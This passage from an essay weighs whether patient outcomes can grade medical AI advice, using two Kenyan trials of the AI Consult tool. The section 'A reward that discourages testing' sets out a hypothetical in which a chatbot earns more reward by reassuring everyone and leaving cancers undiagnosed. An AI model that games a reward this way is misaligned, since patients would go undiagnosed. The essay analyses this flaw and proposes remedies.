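Many of the labels also record doctors' decisions. A patient goes on a ventilator because a doctor thinks it necessary, so a model that predicts this event has partly learned to predict what doctors decide. More importantly, researchers can use later notes to check a forecast, but not to evaluate advice that nobody followed.

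### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Putting a model into use and following the patients avoids that gap. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has done this with AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own.

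*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

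The physicians' ratings depended on the notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write better notes. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer, the rating could improve without any change in care. Patients' own reports avoid this problem, but most people recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does, so better care can improve these reports only a little.

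*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure in patients within 14 days, and experts decided which events counted as failures. At the trial's launch, one of its leaders described treatment failures to GeekWire in terms of unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths (*PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*).

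| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, treatment failure was more common with the tool. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics: at the largest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial does not show whether the tool reduced treatment failure.

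Experts' opinions of the notes were much more favourable. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no evidence of better antibiotic or malaria prescribing, and patients were equally satisfied with or without the tool. The University of Birmingham's headline was *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial can't show whether decisions improved in ways that rarely affect recovery within two weeks, or whether the gains partly reflect better record-keeping.

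The trial was likely to detect only a large fall in treatment failures. By the formula used for MASAI, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%. Detecting a fall to 1.8% would require about 73,000 patients per group, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult helped a clinical officer notice a possible heart defect in an infant whom she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed it. Early treatment could change that child's life even if it didn't prevent a treatment failure in the first 14 days.

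### One outcome for a long answer

Even a large trial shows little about which parts of an answer were useful. If a patient recovers after ten pieces of advice, all ten get the same credit, including any that were harmful. Developers could compare two versions of an answer that differ by one sentence, such as a warning to call an ambulance if symptoms return. If that sentence cut deaths from two per 1,000 users to one, they would need about 23,500 users per version to detect the effect, by the same formula. A clinician who knows that the warning matters can mark it as missing in seconds.

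People may also ignore the advice. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. If some advice prevents ten treatment failures per 1,000 patients who follow it, but only one patient in five does, the average benefit falls to two per 1,000, and a trial needs about 25 times as many patients to detect it. Comparing only those who followed the advice with those who didn't would reintroduce confounding.

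When people use a chatbot at home, its developer usually doesn't know what they did next. Linking their conversations to medical records could help but would require their consent.

### A reward that discourages testing

Outcome rewards can also favor bad advice that expert grading would probably catch. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 50 of them have cancer. The developer rewards each conversation if the user's record shows no cancer diagnosis within a year, assuming that good advice keeps people healthy. If the chatbot sends everyone for tests, doctors find all 50 cancers, and 950 conversations earn the reward. If it reassures everyone, doctors find only ten within the year, and 990 conversations earn it.

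| | Recommends tests to everyone | Reassures everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recorded within a year | 50 | 10 |
| Conversations rewarded | 950 | 990 |
| Cancers still undiagnosed | 0 | 40 |

The reward is higher for the advice that leaves 40 people with an undiagnosed cancer, because their records look healthy.

The log score doesn't solve this if the same model gives the advice and forecasts the diagnosis. The model gets a higher average reward by reassuring everyone (−0.06, with a best forecast of 1%) than by recommending tests for everyone (−0.20, with a best forecast of 5%). The log score encourages honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't influence the outcome. The study by Turtel and colleagues meets this condition because the patients had left hospital long before the model read the notes.

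Developers could use one model to forecast and another to advise, or offer tests to a random sample of the users the chatbot reassured. They could also base the reward on events that a missed cancer makes more likely, such as an emergency admission or death, but these may take years to appear. Rewarding every recorded diagnosis would create the opposite problem, because the chatbot would get more reward by sending everyone for tests, and overdiagnosed cancers would count as successes.

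### Questions that an outcome could grade

Whether an outcome can grade an answer depends on the question:

| Question to a language model | Possible source of the grade | Can an outcome grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mole a melanoma? | Biopsy | Yes, if someone takes a biopsy |
| Will this patient need a ventilator before discharge? | Later notes | Yes, as a forecast under current care |
| Which of these two drugs prevents more strokes? | Randomised trial | Yes, on average but not for one patient |
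| Should I go to hospital with this chest pain? | Tests and 30-day follow-up | Partly, if follow-up includes people who stay at home |
| Should I have chemotherapy that might give me three more months? | Survival and quality of life | Partly, because the patient has to weigh them |
| What does this word in my scan report mean? | Medical reference work | No, but a reader can check it |
| How do I tell my children that I'm ill? | Judgment of the family or a counsellor | No |

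Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should still judge empathy, social norms and ethics. A single conversation often mixes these with questions of fact. A patient who asks about chemotherapy, for example, needs an accurate estimate of survival and a considerate explanation. Developers could check the estimate against trial results and have people grade the explanation separately, so that a kind tone doesn't make up for a wrong estimate.
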